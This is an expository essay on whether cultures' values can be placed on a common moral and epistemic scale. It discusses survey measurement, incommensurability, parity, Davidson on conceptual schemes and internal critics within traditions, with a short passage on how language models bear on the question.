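# Can the values of different cultures be measured on a common moral and epistemic scale?

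## What would a common scale for different cultures' values be?

Cultures differ in what they praise and forbid, and in what they count as good grounds for belief. A common scale would be a set of dimensions on which an observer could place two or more cultures and compare their positions. Survey researchers routinely build such scales. Philosophers have long argued over whether some values cannot be measured on any shared scale, and computer scientists took up the question once AI systems began answering moral questions in many languages. People in these fields mean different things by "scale", and some of their disagreements come only from that difference.

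### Value systems, cultures and countries

A value system is the set of things that a person, group or tradition treats as good, required or forbidden, together with their relative importance. Relative importance matters most, because nearly everyone values both honesty and comfort, but people differ over which they will give up for the other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who designed some of the most widely used value questionnaires, describes values in *Understanding values* (2022) as desirable goals that people rank against one another. He holds that this ranking guides action because almost any act serves some values and works against others. For example, his chapter *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, from about 2003, says that churchgoing may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working somewhat against pleasure, independence and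 excitement. Schwartz distinguishes values from norms, which concern particular acts. The broader definition of a value system given above includes both, because much of the disagreement between cultures is about particular prohibitions.

Culture is harder to define. Taras, Steel and Kirkman note in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016) that two anthropologists had counted 164 definitions by 1952. Most definitions share a core of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts that a population has in common and that change slowly. This core doesn't include national borders, but large surveys usually report their results by country, so a country stands in for a culture, sometimes badly. The British created modern Nigeria in 1914, for example, by merging two adjoining colonies for administrative convenience.

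Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies of work-related values, such as how far people accept unequal power or put themselves before the group. Only 16–21% of the variation lay between countries rather than within them. Occupation, sorted into seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Their data come from one framework and one area of life. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) covered a much wider range of questions in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*. They found that the share of variation between countries depended heavily on the topic but stayed below half even in the most variable areas of life.

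Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, in *On "Nationology"*, object that culture is collective, and that averaging over many individuals cancels out random variation and leaves a real national tendency. Both sides can be right, because national averages can differ and still be a poor guide to any particular citizen. Suppose a fifth of the variation in some value lies between countries, and answers follow bell curves. Take one country a standard deviation above the average of all countries, and another a standard deviation below. A random resident of the lower-scoring country will outscore a random resident of the higher-scoring one about a quarter of the time.

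Values also vary with education within a country. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, used the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich, democratic) for the people on whom psychologists had based most of their claims about human nature. In leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Adding more countries only partly fixes this. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, compared 268,992 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people tended to be closer to WEIRD countries in their beliefs, values and behaviour. Income did not show the same pattern. According to the London School of Economics (LSE) notice *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), Russians with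 little schooling were culturally very distant from Americans, while Russians with degrees were much closer. A researcher who compares students in Nairobi with students in New York may therefore badly underestimate the distance between the two cultures.

### Four levels of scale

In an invented example, researchers ask people in society A to rate the importance of care, loyalty and purity from 1 to 5, and the average ratings are 5, 3 and 1. In society B they are 5, 4 and 3. Society C's language has no word that matches "loyalty". These averages aren't enough to show that people in B value purity three times as much as people in A.

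Whether that follows depends on what kind of scale the numbers come from. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Stevens had single scales in mind. Comparing two societies also requires aligning their scales, and it helps to distinguish four levels of alignment, each more demanding than the one before.

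| What the societies share | What an observer can then say |
|---|---|
| Dimensions | People in A and B both have views on care, loyalty and purity |
| Order | Both put care first and purity last |
| Distances | In both, loyalty lies halfway between care and purity |
| Zero and unit | B's people give purity more weight than A's do |

Two societies, A and B, share a loyalty dimension only if "loyalty" means the same thing in both. Survey methodologists set a stricter condition, called measurement invariance, which requires a questionnaire to relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Society C has no loyalty score, which is different from a score of zero. Its people may never desert a friend or a cousin, and may talk about this with three different words, none of which a translator would render as "loyalty". An observer also doesn't have to treat loyalty as a separate dimension.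 Schwartz's list of ten basic values puts "loyal" under benevolence, with "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving". That broader heading might fit all three societies, but it would combine loyalty and kindness into one score and lose a distinction that people in A and B draw. Meanwhile, C's ratings of care and purity remain usable, so a scale can cover all three societies on some dimensions and only two on others.

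At the level of order, the numbers carry a ranking and nothing else. One could rewrite A's ratings as 100, 2 and 1 without losing anything. Rankings can still be informative: Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report broad agreement around the world that honesty and other prosocial values matter a great deal and that wealth and power matter much less, with little consensus about pleasure. They also need no unit of value. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns against sliding from "nothing measures how much better this is" to "nobody can say which is better". (Options that are neither better, worse nor equal raise a further problem, which philosophers discuss as incommensurability between options.)

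Distances are where the toy case becomes awkward. Temperature is the usual model. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, and a formula of the form *x′* = *ax* + *b* converts one into the other without loss. Now halve each of A's ratings and add 2.5:

- care: 0.5 × 5 + 2.5 = 5
- loyalty: 0.5 × 3 + 2.5 = 4
- purity: 0.5 × 1 + 2.5 = 3

These are B's ratings exactly. So if nothing ties the two societies' zeros and units together, the data fit two explanations equally well. A and B may have identical values, with B's people avoiding the bottom of the answer sheet, or B's people may care far more about purity. The six numbers alone can't show which is true. An anchor would help, meaning an item that researchers know or assume to mean the same in both groups. One anchor is not enough, because the formula has two unknowns. Even if a 5 for care means the same in both places,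 the size of a step down from 5 could still differ.

With a shared unit, an observer can say that the gap between care and purity is twice as wide in culture A as in culture B. With a shared zero as well, the observer can say that purity scores two points higher in B than in A. Saying that purity matters three times as much in B would require a zero that means no importance at all. Chang points out that 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, whereas a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. A questionnaire that runs from 1 to 5 has no such zero, so its scores can't support a claim of "three times as much" even if the cultures share a unit and a reference point. Strictly speaking, even averaging the scores is questionable. Stevens thought most scales in psychology were only ordinal, so taking means assumes equal steps that nobody has established, but he did not want to outlaw the practice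 because it often leads to useful results.

White and Muthukrishna used an index of cultural distance, the cultural fixation index, which other researchers have turned into a score for how WEIRD a country is. In *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?*, a review of samples in organisational research, the United States scores 0, and other countries can in theory score up to 1 depending on how much they differ from it. Two countries with the same score may still be far apart from each other, because their values can differ from American values in different ways.

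The failure of one scale, though, does not mean that every scale will fail. The word "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. But as Chang points out, both lengths can be placed on the scale of real numbers.

### Describing, judging and agreeing

Even if researchers find a shared zero and unit, and B's people do give purity more weight, that doesn't show that those people are right to do so. A descriptive scale records what people value, while a normative scale ranks values or choices as better or worse. The two are easy to confuse because the things a descriptive scale records are themselves judgements. Schwartz says that people use their values as standards for deciding what is good or bad. But a researcher can record that B's people condemn impurity without condemning it too.

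The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a convention of treating a value comparison as a relation between two things and the consideration by which someone compares them. Two careers may be comparable in financial stability but not in the sense of purpose they bring. Similarly, a good enough questionnaire could rank societies A and B by the weight their members give purity. Ranking them by moral merit requires a reason to think that purity deserves that weight, and neither interviewing more people nor averaging the results will supply one. The mean of 1 and 3 is 2, which describes the two societies taken together but does not show why anybody should live by it.

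Cultures can also have commensurable values without agreeing. Taras and colleagues' studies measured "power distance", the extent to which less powerful people accept inequality as normal. If one society scored at the top of that scale and another at the bottom, they would disagree about as much as possible, and the common scale would let an observer see that.

The reverse case is harder to spot. Suppose two villages both refuse to fell a forest, one because bare slopes would flood the fields and the other because the ancestors live among the trees. They would give the same answer to a survey question about felling. But if each village were offered a flood wall, the first might start selling timber while the second still refused. It isn't obvious that flood damage and offence to the ancestors belong on one scale. In Schwartz's example from survey practice, someone who picks "protecting freedom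 of speech" as the country's most important goal may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

A researcher might establish that two value systems can be described in the same terms, that they agree, or that their agreement has some authority. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence, or no evidence, for the next.

### Scales for beliefs

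An epistemic scale would measure how people form and judge beliefs, such as how much weight they give to scripture, experiments, the testimony of elders or their own observations. A descriptive epistemic scale seems no harder to build than a descriptive moral one, and researchers do not always separate epistemic values from moral ones. For example, LSE lists analytical thinking as a Western norm alongside individualism and personal freedom.

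The normative version has an advantage over its moral counterpart because people can publicly check many beliefs. If A's farmers trust an elder's rain forecasts and B's farmers trust a barometer, someone can count how often each is right over ten seasons, and both groups can see whether it rained. People have no agreed way to check claims about the importance of purity like this, even if, as some philosophers think, those claims are true or false in just the way forecasts are. Still, accuracy does not settle every epistemic question. One community may prefer to suspend belief rather than risk error, while another may accept more errors in order to learn more truths, and the forecasting record does not show which policy is better.

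Sometimes the parties may lack even the shared concepts they need to state their dispute. Chang gives the example of a rock rolling downhill. Aristotelian physicists explained it by the purpose of the rock's matter, Newtonians by gravity, and followers of the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend have held that one can properly understand or justify each theory only within its own framework. Two such traditions are incommensurable when they have no common language or standard for judging both. Chang adds that what exactly this amounts to "remains somewhat obscure".

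### Why the question reached machine learning

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, usually on an enormous multilingual collection. The model turns each word or sentence into a pattern of numbers, called a representation, and expressions that people use in similar ways tend to have similar patterns. Developers then usually shape the model's behaviour with examples, ratings or written principles, in a later stage called post-training.

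Representations are a large part of what brought the question into machine learning. A single model turns texts from many cultures into numbers of the same kind, so a researcher can calculate how far A's word for loyalty lies from each of C's nearest candidates without first settling on a translation. Nobody has to design a scale to get these distances, but they are distances between patterns of language use. Researchers have to test whether they also track differences in what people value, and so could serve as a common scale for values. The texts are also uneven, because some societies, and some people within each society, publish far more than others. When models from several companies give the same verdict on a moral question, the cause may be something common to the world's texts, or the companies may have rewarded similar answers in post-training.

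## Can options be ranked when the values behind them share no measure?

Two options can be hard to compare even within one culture. Someone who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist may know a great deal about both careers and still be unable to say which would be better. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Incommensurable traditions raise a different problem. If incommensurable options exist within a single value system, a scale that covers several value systems won't be able to rank them either.

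### The case for a single measure

Value monism, the view that a single value lies behind all others, offers one way to rank unlike things. As Chang explains, Jeremy Bentham held that all values are quantities of pleasure, while John Stuart Mill held that they are quantities or qualities of happiness. On Bentham's view, law and music are both ways of producing pleasure, so choosing between them only requires working out which produces more. Mill's view makes ranking harder because it adds quality as a second dimension. Chang contrasts the sharp rush of pleasure at welcome news with the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. It isn't obvious how much of one is worth how much of the other, so monism alone doesn't guarantee a ranking.

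A complete ranking doesn't require monism either. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz list five kinds of incommensurability that James Griffin distinguished in 1986, some of which don't prevent ranking. A person could still put every option in order if, for instance, values were irreducibly many, or if any amount of one outweighed any amount of another. Griffin had earlier debated with the legal scholar Laurence Tribe whether some values differ so much that small improvements could never make up the difference. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) thinks convincing cases are hard to find, because a superb example of one kind can usually be ranked above a pitiful example of another.

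Donald Regan argued that any two options can be compared, because practical reason requires it. On a common view, a rational choice must be at least as good as every alternative, so a gap in the ranking would leave a person with no rational choice. This is a good reason to want a complete ranking, but a weaker reason to believe that one exists.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue from language that for any adjective, and any two things it applies to, one is at least as good, funny or healthy as the other. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. This inference seems valid, as it does with "funny", "healthy" or an invented adjective. But if the two papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Someone might object that speakers have overgeneralised from easy cases. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reply that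 such habits of inference help to fix what the words mean, so anyone who calls them a mistake has a lot to explain. In a companion paper, they draw further conclusions about preference, credence and choice, and accept that some readers will find these so implausible that they reject the starting point.

### The small improvement argument

The main argument on the other side uses Joseph Raz's example of a person equally suited to a career in law and a career in music. It has three premises:

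1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is still not better than the musical one.

So the two original careers aren't equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other, just as adding a millimetre to one of two equally long sticks makes it the longer one. Premise 1 already rules out either career being better or worse than the other, so none of the three usual relations holds.

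Premise 2 is hard to deny, so the argument depends on the other two. For readers who distrust their verdicts about particular careers, Chang offers a more abstract version, which uses a series of legal careers that differ only in salary. The legal career is better than the musical one if the salary is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. If adding a single dollar can never change a legal career from worse than the musical career to better, then some legal career in between is neither better nor worse. It can't be equally good, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two careers are only a dollar apart.

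An invented example shows how the pattern can arise without anyone being confused. The lawyer scores 8 for money and 2 for artistry, the clarinettist scores 2 and 8, and the improved lawyer scores 9 and 2. In this example, any weight on money from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, and artistry gets the rest. With a weight of *w* on money, the lawyer's total is 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*), and the other totals are calculated the same way.

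| Career | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Improved lawyer | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Clarinettist | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The improved lawyer beats the original lawyer at every weight. The clarinettist beats both lawyers at 0.3 and loses to both at 0.7. If "better" means ahead at every admissible weight, the result is a partial order, which is a consistent ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. It is consistent because if X is ahead of Y at every weight, and Y is ahead of Z at every weight, then X is ahead of Z at every weight. Being unranked is different from being equal, because two options that are equal to a third must be equal to each other. Both lawyers are unranked against the clarinettist, but the improved lawyer is better than the original.

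The two lawyers' totals must be compared at each weight separately. The original lawyer's total ranges from 3.8 to 6.2 and the improved lawyer's from 4.1 to 6.9. Because those ranges overlap, they don't establish on their own that the improved lawyer is better, which is the one ranking that nobody doubts.

Judgements about evidence can have the same structure. Dorr and colleagues quote a 1921 example from John Maynard Keynes, who imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set is larger, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation of wider scope. Keynes thought the question of which generalisation is most probable had no answer.

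### Ignorance and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what a range of weights like this represents. Perhaps one weight is correct and nobody knows which. If the correct weight on money is 0.6, the legal career is better by 1.2 points and premise 1 is false. This view is a natural one to take of careers, which are hard to assess.

Chang replies with a case that ignorance doesn't seem to explain. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. People are authorities on what tastes better to them, so there seems to be no hidden fact to miss. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the first drink fades, and Chang suggests comparing two dresses side by side instead. Nobody has that authority about careers or social institutions.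 For these, Chang relies on cases such as a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither is more talented, which is different from concluding that it can't tell. Such judgements count for something, but they are weaker evidence than the coffee case, because committees can be confidently wrong.

John Broome and others think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even when we know how many hairs they have. On this view, each admissible weight is one way of making "better career" precise. At every such weight, the lawyer's career is better than, worse than or equal to the clarinettist's, so one of the three usual relations holds, but it is indeterminate which. Broome therefore says that "law is the better career" is neither true nor false, whereas defenders of incommensurability say that it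 is false.

Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. If a block in the middle of the earlier series of legal careers is incommensurable with the musical career, the block's edges are presumably blurred. Near its upper edge, then, there is a legal career that is not worse than the musical career, but it is indeterminate whether it is better. Broome's "collapsing principle", as Dorr and colleagues word it, is that if *y* is not more *F* than *x*, and it is not determinately false that *x* is more *F* than *y*, then *x* is more *F* than *y*. By this principle the legal career is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. The block would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and it is hard to believe that "better" has such sharp boundaries.

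But the principle has counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues imagine someone soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Suppose the original bronze weighs 100 kg, the crown weighs 5 kg, and it is currently indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue weighs more than 100 kg. The same reasoning about the bronze and crown together shows that the statue weighs less than 105 kg. These two results imply that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which nobody believes.

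One can hold the vagueness view without this principle, and Dorr and colleagues hold a version of it themselves. The view is appealing because it assumes less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers argue that evaluative words are vague anyway, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, there is no need for a more mysterious relation.

Chang objects that people settle borderline cases and hard comparisons differently. If Jack has to sort Herbert, a borderline case, as "bald" or "not bald", he may as well toss a coin, and if Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they don't really disagree. But if Jack and Jill have to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, tossing a coin or picking a weighting at random would be out of place, because they would still have something to argue about. Dorr and colleagues reply that the line between good careers and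 the rest is vague if anything is, yet people don't think a coin toss settles that either. This reply seems right to the extent that people can seriously dispute how vague words apply, and it weakens Chang's test considerably.

Dorr and colleagues also argue against any gap in the ranking. A good career, they say, is surely better than one that isn't good. The line between good and not good has to fall somewhere in the series of salaries. Suppose it falls between the two lawyers' careers, so that the improved one just qualifies as good and the original just fails. If the clarinettist's career is good, it is better than the original lawyer's. If it isn't good, it is worse than the improved lawyer's. Either way, the clarinettist's career is ranked against at least one of them.

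*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) defends gaps against this argument. One possible defence is to give up the principle about good careers. For example, the test for a good career could be a score of at least 4.5 at every admissible weight. A teacher with 5 for money and 5 for artistry always scores 5 and passes. The clarinettist fails, scoring only 3.8 when the weight on money is 0.7, but beats the teacher with 6.2 when that weight is 0.3. So the teacher's career is good and the clarinettist's isn't, yet the teacher's isn't better. These verdicts are consistent, though many people will find them odd.

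### Imprecise equality, parity and permissible preferences

Derek Parfit agreed that hard cases exist, but he didn't think ignorance or vague words explained them. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit described the First Poet and the Novelist as roughly equal, and later as imprecisely equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", so more research would not remove it. He said less about what the relation is than about what it isn't, and philosophers still disagree over how to interpret it.

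Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds between options that are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. The small improvement argument shows at most that the three usual relations fail. To show that the options are still comparable, Chang adds the chaining argument:

- Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they aren't equally creative.
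- Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to the hopeless "Talentlessi".
- Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.
- Between such different artists, a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
- Climbing back up the line one sculptor at a time, Mozart is therefore comparable with Michelangelo.

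The argument depends most on its fourth step, and Chang admits that this step has exceptions. Suppose one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Then a state that gives two people well-being of 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. If the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first. Because a small change can make the states comparable under such a rule, Chang restricts the step to cases where people balance considerations against each other instead of applying a fixed rule. Each change must also alter an option in only one respect. Raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 might bring membership of the upper class, which is a new consideration.

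Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument is a sorites, like the argument that a single grain must be a heap because removing one grain never destroys a heap. Chang had already replied that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number and adding one to a natural number gives another, so every number reached this way is natural. Chang also suggests that "comparable", unlike "bald", doesn't come in degrees, but concedes that this may not be decisive.

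The career example gives another reason for caution. If the clarinettist's artistry drops from 8 to 4.6 and everything else stays the same, the clarinettist still beats the original lawyer at one end of the range of weights. At 4.5 the lawyer wins at every weight, so a tenth of a point turns an unranked pair into a ranked one. Chang could answer that this gap comes from a rule that people don't follow when they weigh real careers. But then the chaining argument works only for someone who already knows that the hard cases aren't like this one. Chang also argues, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that parity can't be represented by giving each option an interval of values, so the ranges in the example shouldn't be taken as a model of it.

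Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value through preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, X is better than Y if reason requires people to prefer X, and the two are on a par if people may prefer X and may also prefer Y. The weights fit this account because each can stand for the preferences of one reasonable person. There are four possible attitudes to a pair: preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference, and having no preference. Reason must permit at least one of these and might permit any combination, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz regards these only as logical possibilities, some of which may never occur.

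Dorr and colleagues object that, on this account, one option can be at least as good as another without being better, even when the second is not at least as good as the first. For example, if the range of weights is narrowed to 0.5–0.7, the lawyer and the clarinettist tie at 0.5, and the lawyer wins at every other weight. People are then rationally required to prefer law or be indifferent, but they are not required to prefer law. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. The account is attractive for comparing cultures because it allows two people to have opposite preferences without either being mistaken, but it still needs a way to decide which preferences are permissible.

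### What a partial order can decide

A partial order can rule options out even when it doesn't identify a best one. Someone offered all three careers should never take the original lawyer's, because the improved version is better at every weight. Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which requires an option at least as good as all the others, from maximising, which only requires one that isn't worse than any other. No career here is optimal, but the improved lawyer's and the clarinettist's are both maximal. Large improvements can also make it possible to rank two options that couldn't be ranked before. If the lawyer's artistry rises from 2 to 6, because the firm allows time for an orchestra, law is better than music at every weight.

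Partial orders can sometimes rank risky options too. Caspar Hare asked what to do when two prizes are on a par and someone offers to improve both. Suppose the improved clarinettist has 2 for money and 9 for artistry. Ticket X gives the improved lawyer's career on heads and the improved clarinettist's on tails. Ticket Y gives the ordinary clarinettist's career on heads and the ordinary lawyer's on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two tickets give careers that can't be ranked against each other. But X averages 5.5 at every weight and Y averages 5, so X ranks higher whatever the weights. Hare also favours X, though philosophers haven't reached a consensus.

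Choices made one at a time are more dangerous, because they can leave a person worse off even when no single choice is for something worse. Someone could swap the improved legal career for the musical one, and later swap the musical one for the original legal career. Broome answers that someone who chose music over the improved legal career has also implicitly chosen it over any worse legal career, and should stick to that decision unless they repudiate it.

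The weights depend on people being willing to make trade-offs, and sometimes they aren't. Raz describes the indignation people feel when offered money to leave a spouse for a month. He thinks certain relationships require people to refuse to compare companionship with money, and that social conventions give the refusal its meaning. Chang points out that people who wouldn't give up a friendship for money would give up money for a friendship, which suggests that they rank friendship far above money. A taboo on a trade is therefore poor evidence that the people who observe it have no ranking.

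A scale that has to respect more than one tradition leaves more pairs of options unranked. Suppose one tradition accepts weights on money from 0.3 to 0.45 and another accepts weights from 0.5 to 0.7, and suppose, generously, that both give the careers the same scores. (Whether two traditions' scores can be put in the same units is a separate problem.) The first tradition ranks the clarinettist above the improved lawyer, and the second ranks them the other way round. A scale that keeps only what both accept still puts the improved lawyer above the original, but it does not rank the clarinettist against the improved lawyer, even though each tradition does.

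A complete scale requires something that the traditions don't jointly supply, such as a single weight, a vote or a rule for breaking ties. This addition could be a discovery if the gaps in the ranking come from ignorance, or an openly acknowledged stipulation if they come from vagueness. On Chang's view, it would need an argument about which considerations matter more, and the two traditions might not accept the same arguments.

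## Can one moral tradition be judged by the standards of another?

Two traditions that weigh money and artistry differently when comparing careers can still agree on what each career is and what counts in its favour. Incommensurable traditions would lack that common ground, and anyone who called one of them better would already be judging by the standards of one side. It isn't even clear that an observer could describe them on the same scale.

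### From rival theories to rival moralities

The idea of incommensurability came into ethics from the history of science. In the 1940s Thomas Kuhn, then a graduate student in physics, was struggling with passages in Aristotle that seemed like nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, they made sense once Kuhn stopped reading "motion" as change of position, because Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and coming into existence. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called successive scientific traditions incommensurable when their members use the same words with different meanings, work on different problems and accept different things as solutions. For example, Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. Many scientists at first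 rejected Newton's theory because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, and followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to explain this. After Newton's theory was accepted, physicists stopped regarding this as a legitimate question.

In the same year, Paul Feyerabend used the word more narrowly. He called two theories incommensurable if their terms differ so much in meaning that no prediction of one can logically contradict, or follow from, a prediction of the other. The meaning of "mass" was supposed to differ in this way between Newton's theory and Einstein's.

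Kuhn and Feyerabend both thought that incommensurable theories can be compared, and Kuhn repeatedly denied thinking otherwise. On Kuhn's account, scientists compare theories for accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and reasonable scientists may weigh these differently, much as reasonable people may differ over how to weigh money against artistry. Feyerabend thought an experiment could favour one incommensurable theory over another. His example was Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a fluid, which supported the atomic theory of heat against its older rival.

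Moral relativists have often wanted a stronger conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), some hold that moral frameworks share too few concepts or standards for their differences to be settled, and that no impartial standpoint is open to every reasonable and well-informed person. J. David Velleman argues that communities don't have the same types of action, so they can't straightforwardly disagree. A community without private property, for instance, would have no act of theft to permit or forbid. Moral incommensurability is also more difficult to answer than the scientific kind, because it is hard to think of a moral counterpart to Brownian motion.

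### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of conceptual schemes too different to compare is confused. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of concepts through which a person or culture organises experience. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the schemes of Hopi and English can't "be calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn, likewise, described the science of the past in the vocabulary of the present. Davidson thought the usual metaphor of different points of view undermines the idea, because different points of view make sense only if there is "a common coordinate system on which to plot them".

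The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers of two languages can share a scheme if someone can translate one language into the other. A wholly different scheme would therefore be a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. To recognise it as a language at all, we would need a test that doesn't depend on translation. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
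3. Organising requires a number of separate things. One can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it makes no sense to organise the closet itself without touching what is in it. If the alien language sorts things that we can pick out, such as lost buttons and stubbed toes, it is already a language much like ours.
4. A theory that fits all the possible evidence is simply a true theory. So an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
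5. We don't understand what truth in a language would be apart from translation. To say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the condition in words that we understand. So a complete failure of translation makes no sense.

The remaining case is a partial failure of translation. Someone starting to interpret a stranger's speech doesn't know what the stranger means or believes, and needs each to work out the other. The only way to start is to assume that the stranger is right about most things. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a "yawl" (the two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands). The friend could be wrong about the mast, but more probably uses the word differently. Davidson, following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, calls this policy charity and argues that it is necessary. An interpreter can identify a disagreement only against a background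 of agreement, and even then no evidence can force the interpreter to call it a difference in concepts rather than a difference in opinion.

Davidson thought it would be "equally wrong" to conclude from this that all human beings share one scheme, because if nobody can make sense of schemes being different, nobody can make sense of their being the same.

Kuhn later replied that understanding a language is not the same as translating it. A historian can learn what Aristotle meant by "motion" without finding an English word for it, just as a child learns a first language without translating anything. This seems right, and it means that step 1 sets too strict a requirement for a foreign scheme. But it does little to help a relativist who claims that traditions are closed to one another. If an outsider can learn the three words that society C uses where others say "loyalty", then outsiders can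 understand C's morality, although a translated questionnaire may still miss it.

### How much shared value charity secures

*The Objectivity of Values* (Davidson 2004) extended the argument from beliefs to values. We work out what people want partly from the things that prompt their wanting, so we have to begin by treating their basic values as similar to our own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the original argument with trees. If another society seemed to disagree with us about nearly everything concerning trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". Critics reply that moral words may be more like "amusing". People find very different things amusing, and we don't take this as a sign that the word has been mistranslated.

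Davidson thought interpretation gives us a basis for comparing people's values, but that "comparability of values does not in itself imply agreed-on standards". He still expected people to agree on basic values if they had the non-evaluative facts straight and fully understood one another. He reasoned that a dispute is genuine only if both parties are talking about the same thing, and that the shared criteria that show this should also show who is right. A disagreement that neither ignorance nor confusion can explain is therefore probably a sign of bad interpretation.

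Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, grants the theory of interpretation for the sake of argument. The conclusions it securely supports are mostly formal. To count as having beliefs and desires at all, people must be fairly consistent and must tend to act on their desires in the light of their beliefs. The further argument from shared criteria has several gaps. The criteria for a moral word may themselves be evaluative, as when the rightness of a compliment depends on whether it will do someone good. The criteria may also not settle unusual cases, and competent speakers may dispute them. Even if two people with different criteria for "justice" have different concepts and so don't really disagree, they still have to decide which concept to live by. Lillehammer remarks that liberals, communists and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but that shared belief is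 unlikely to reassure people caught between them.

Davidson conceded much of this, since he allowed real differences in norms within a common framework. His argument makes it hard to believe that a wholly alien morality could exist, and it gives a reason to expect any two moralities to share some dimensions, but it doesn't establish how much weight anyone should put on fairness.

### Traditions with critics inside them

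The argument so far has treated each tradition as unified. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects to treating cultures as sealed and internally unified wholes. An anthropologist who reports what "the culture" believes has to choose which members to rely on, and those with the most authority may not speak for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the view she rejects to a Mondrian painting, with its clean coloured rectangles, and suggests that real cultures are more like an animated Jackson Pollock.

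Judging a tradition from outside would often mean repeating what some critic within it has said. Before the American Civil War, some Americans already argued against slavery, and its abolition can be seen partly as the acceptance of what people's existing values implied. Disagreement within a culture is also a problem for relativists, who have to say which group's standards make a moral judgement true. If someone's religion forbids abortion and their country's public morality permits it, "true relative to the culture" doesn't settle what that person should do.

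Moody-Adams also doubts that anthropologists have shown that cultures disagree about fundamentals, because it is very hard to establish that two peoples are judging the same act. A people might kill their ageing parents because they believe the dead live on for ever in the condition in which they died. They may care about their parents' welfare just as their horrified neighbours do, and differ from them only in what they believe happens after death.

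This defence has limits, because internal variety can mean more moral disagreement, within cultures as well as between them. It also does not guarantee that every tradition contains the values needed to make every criticism it deserves. The abolitionists could appeal to values that many slaveholders professed, but reformers elsewhere may have no such values to appeal to.

### Failing by one's own standards

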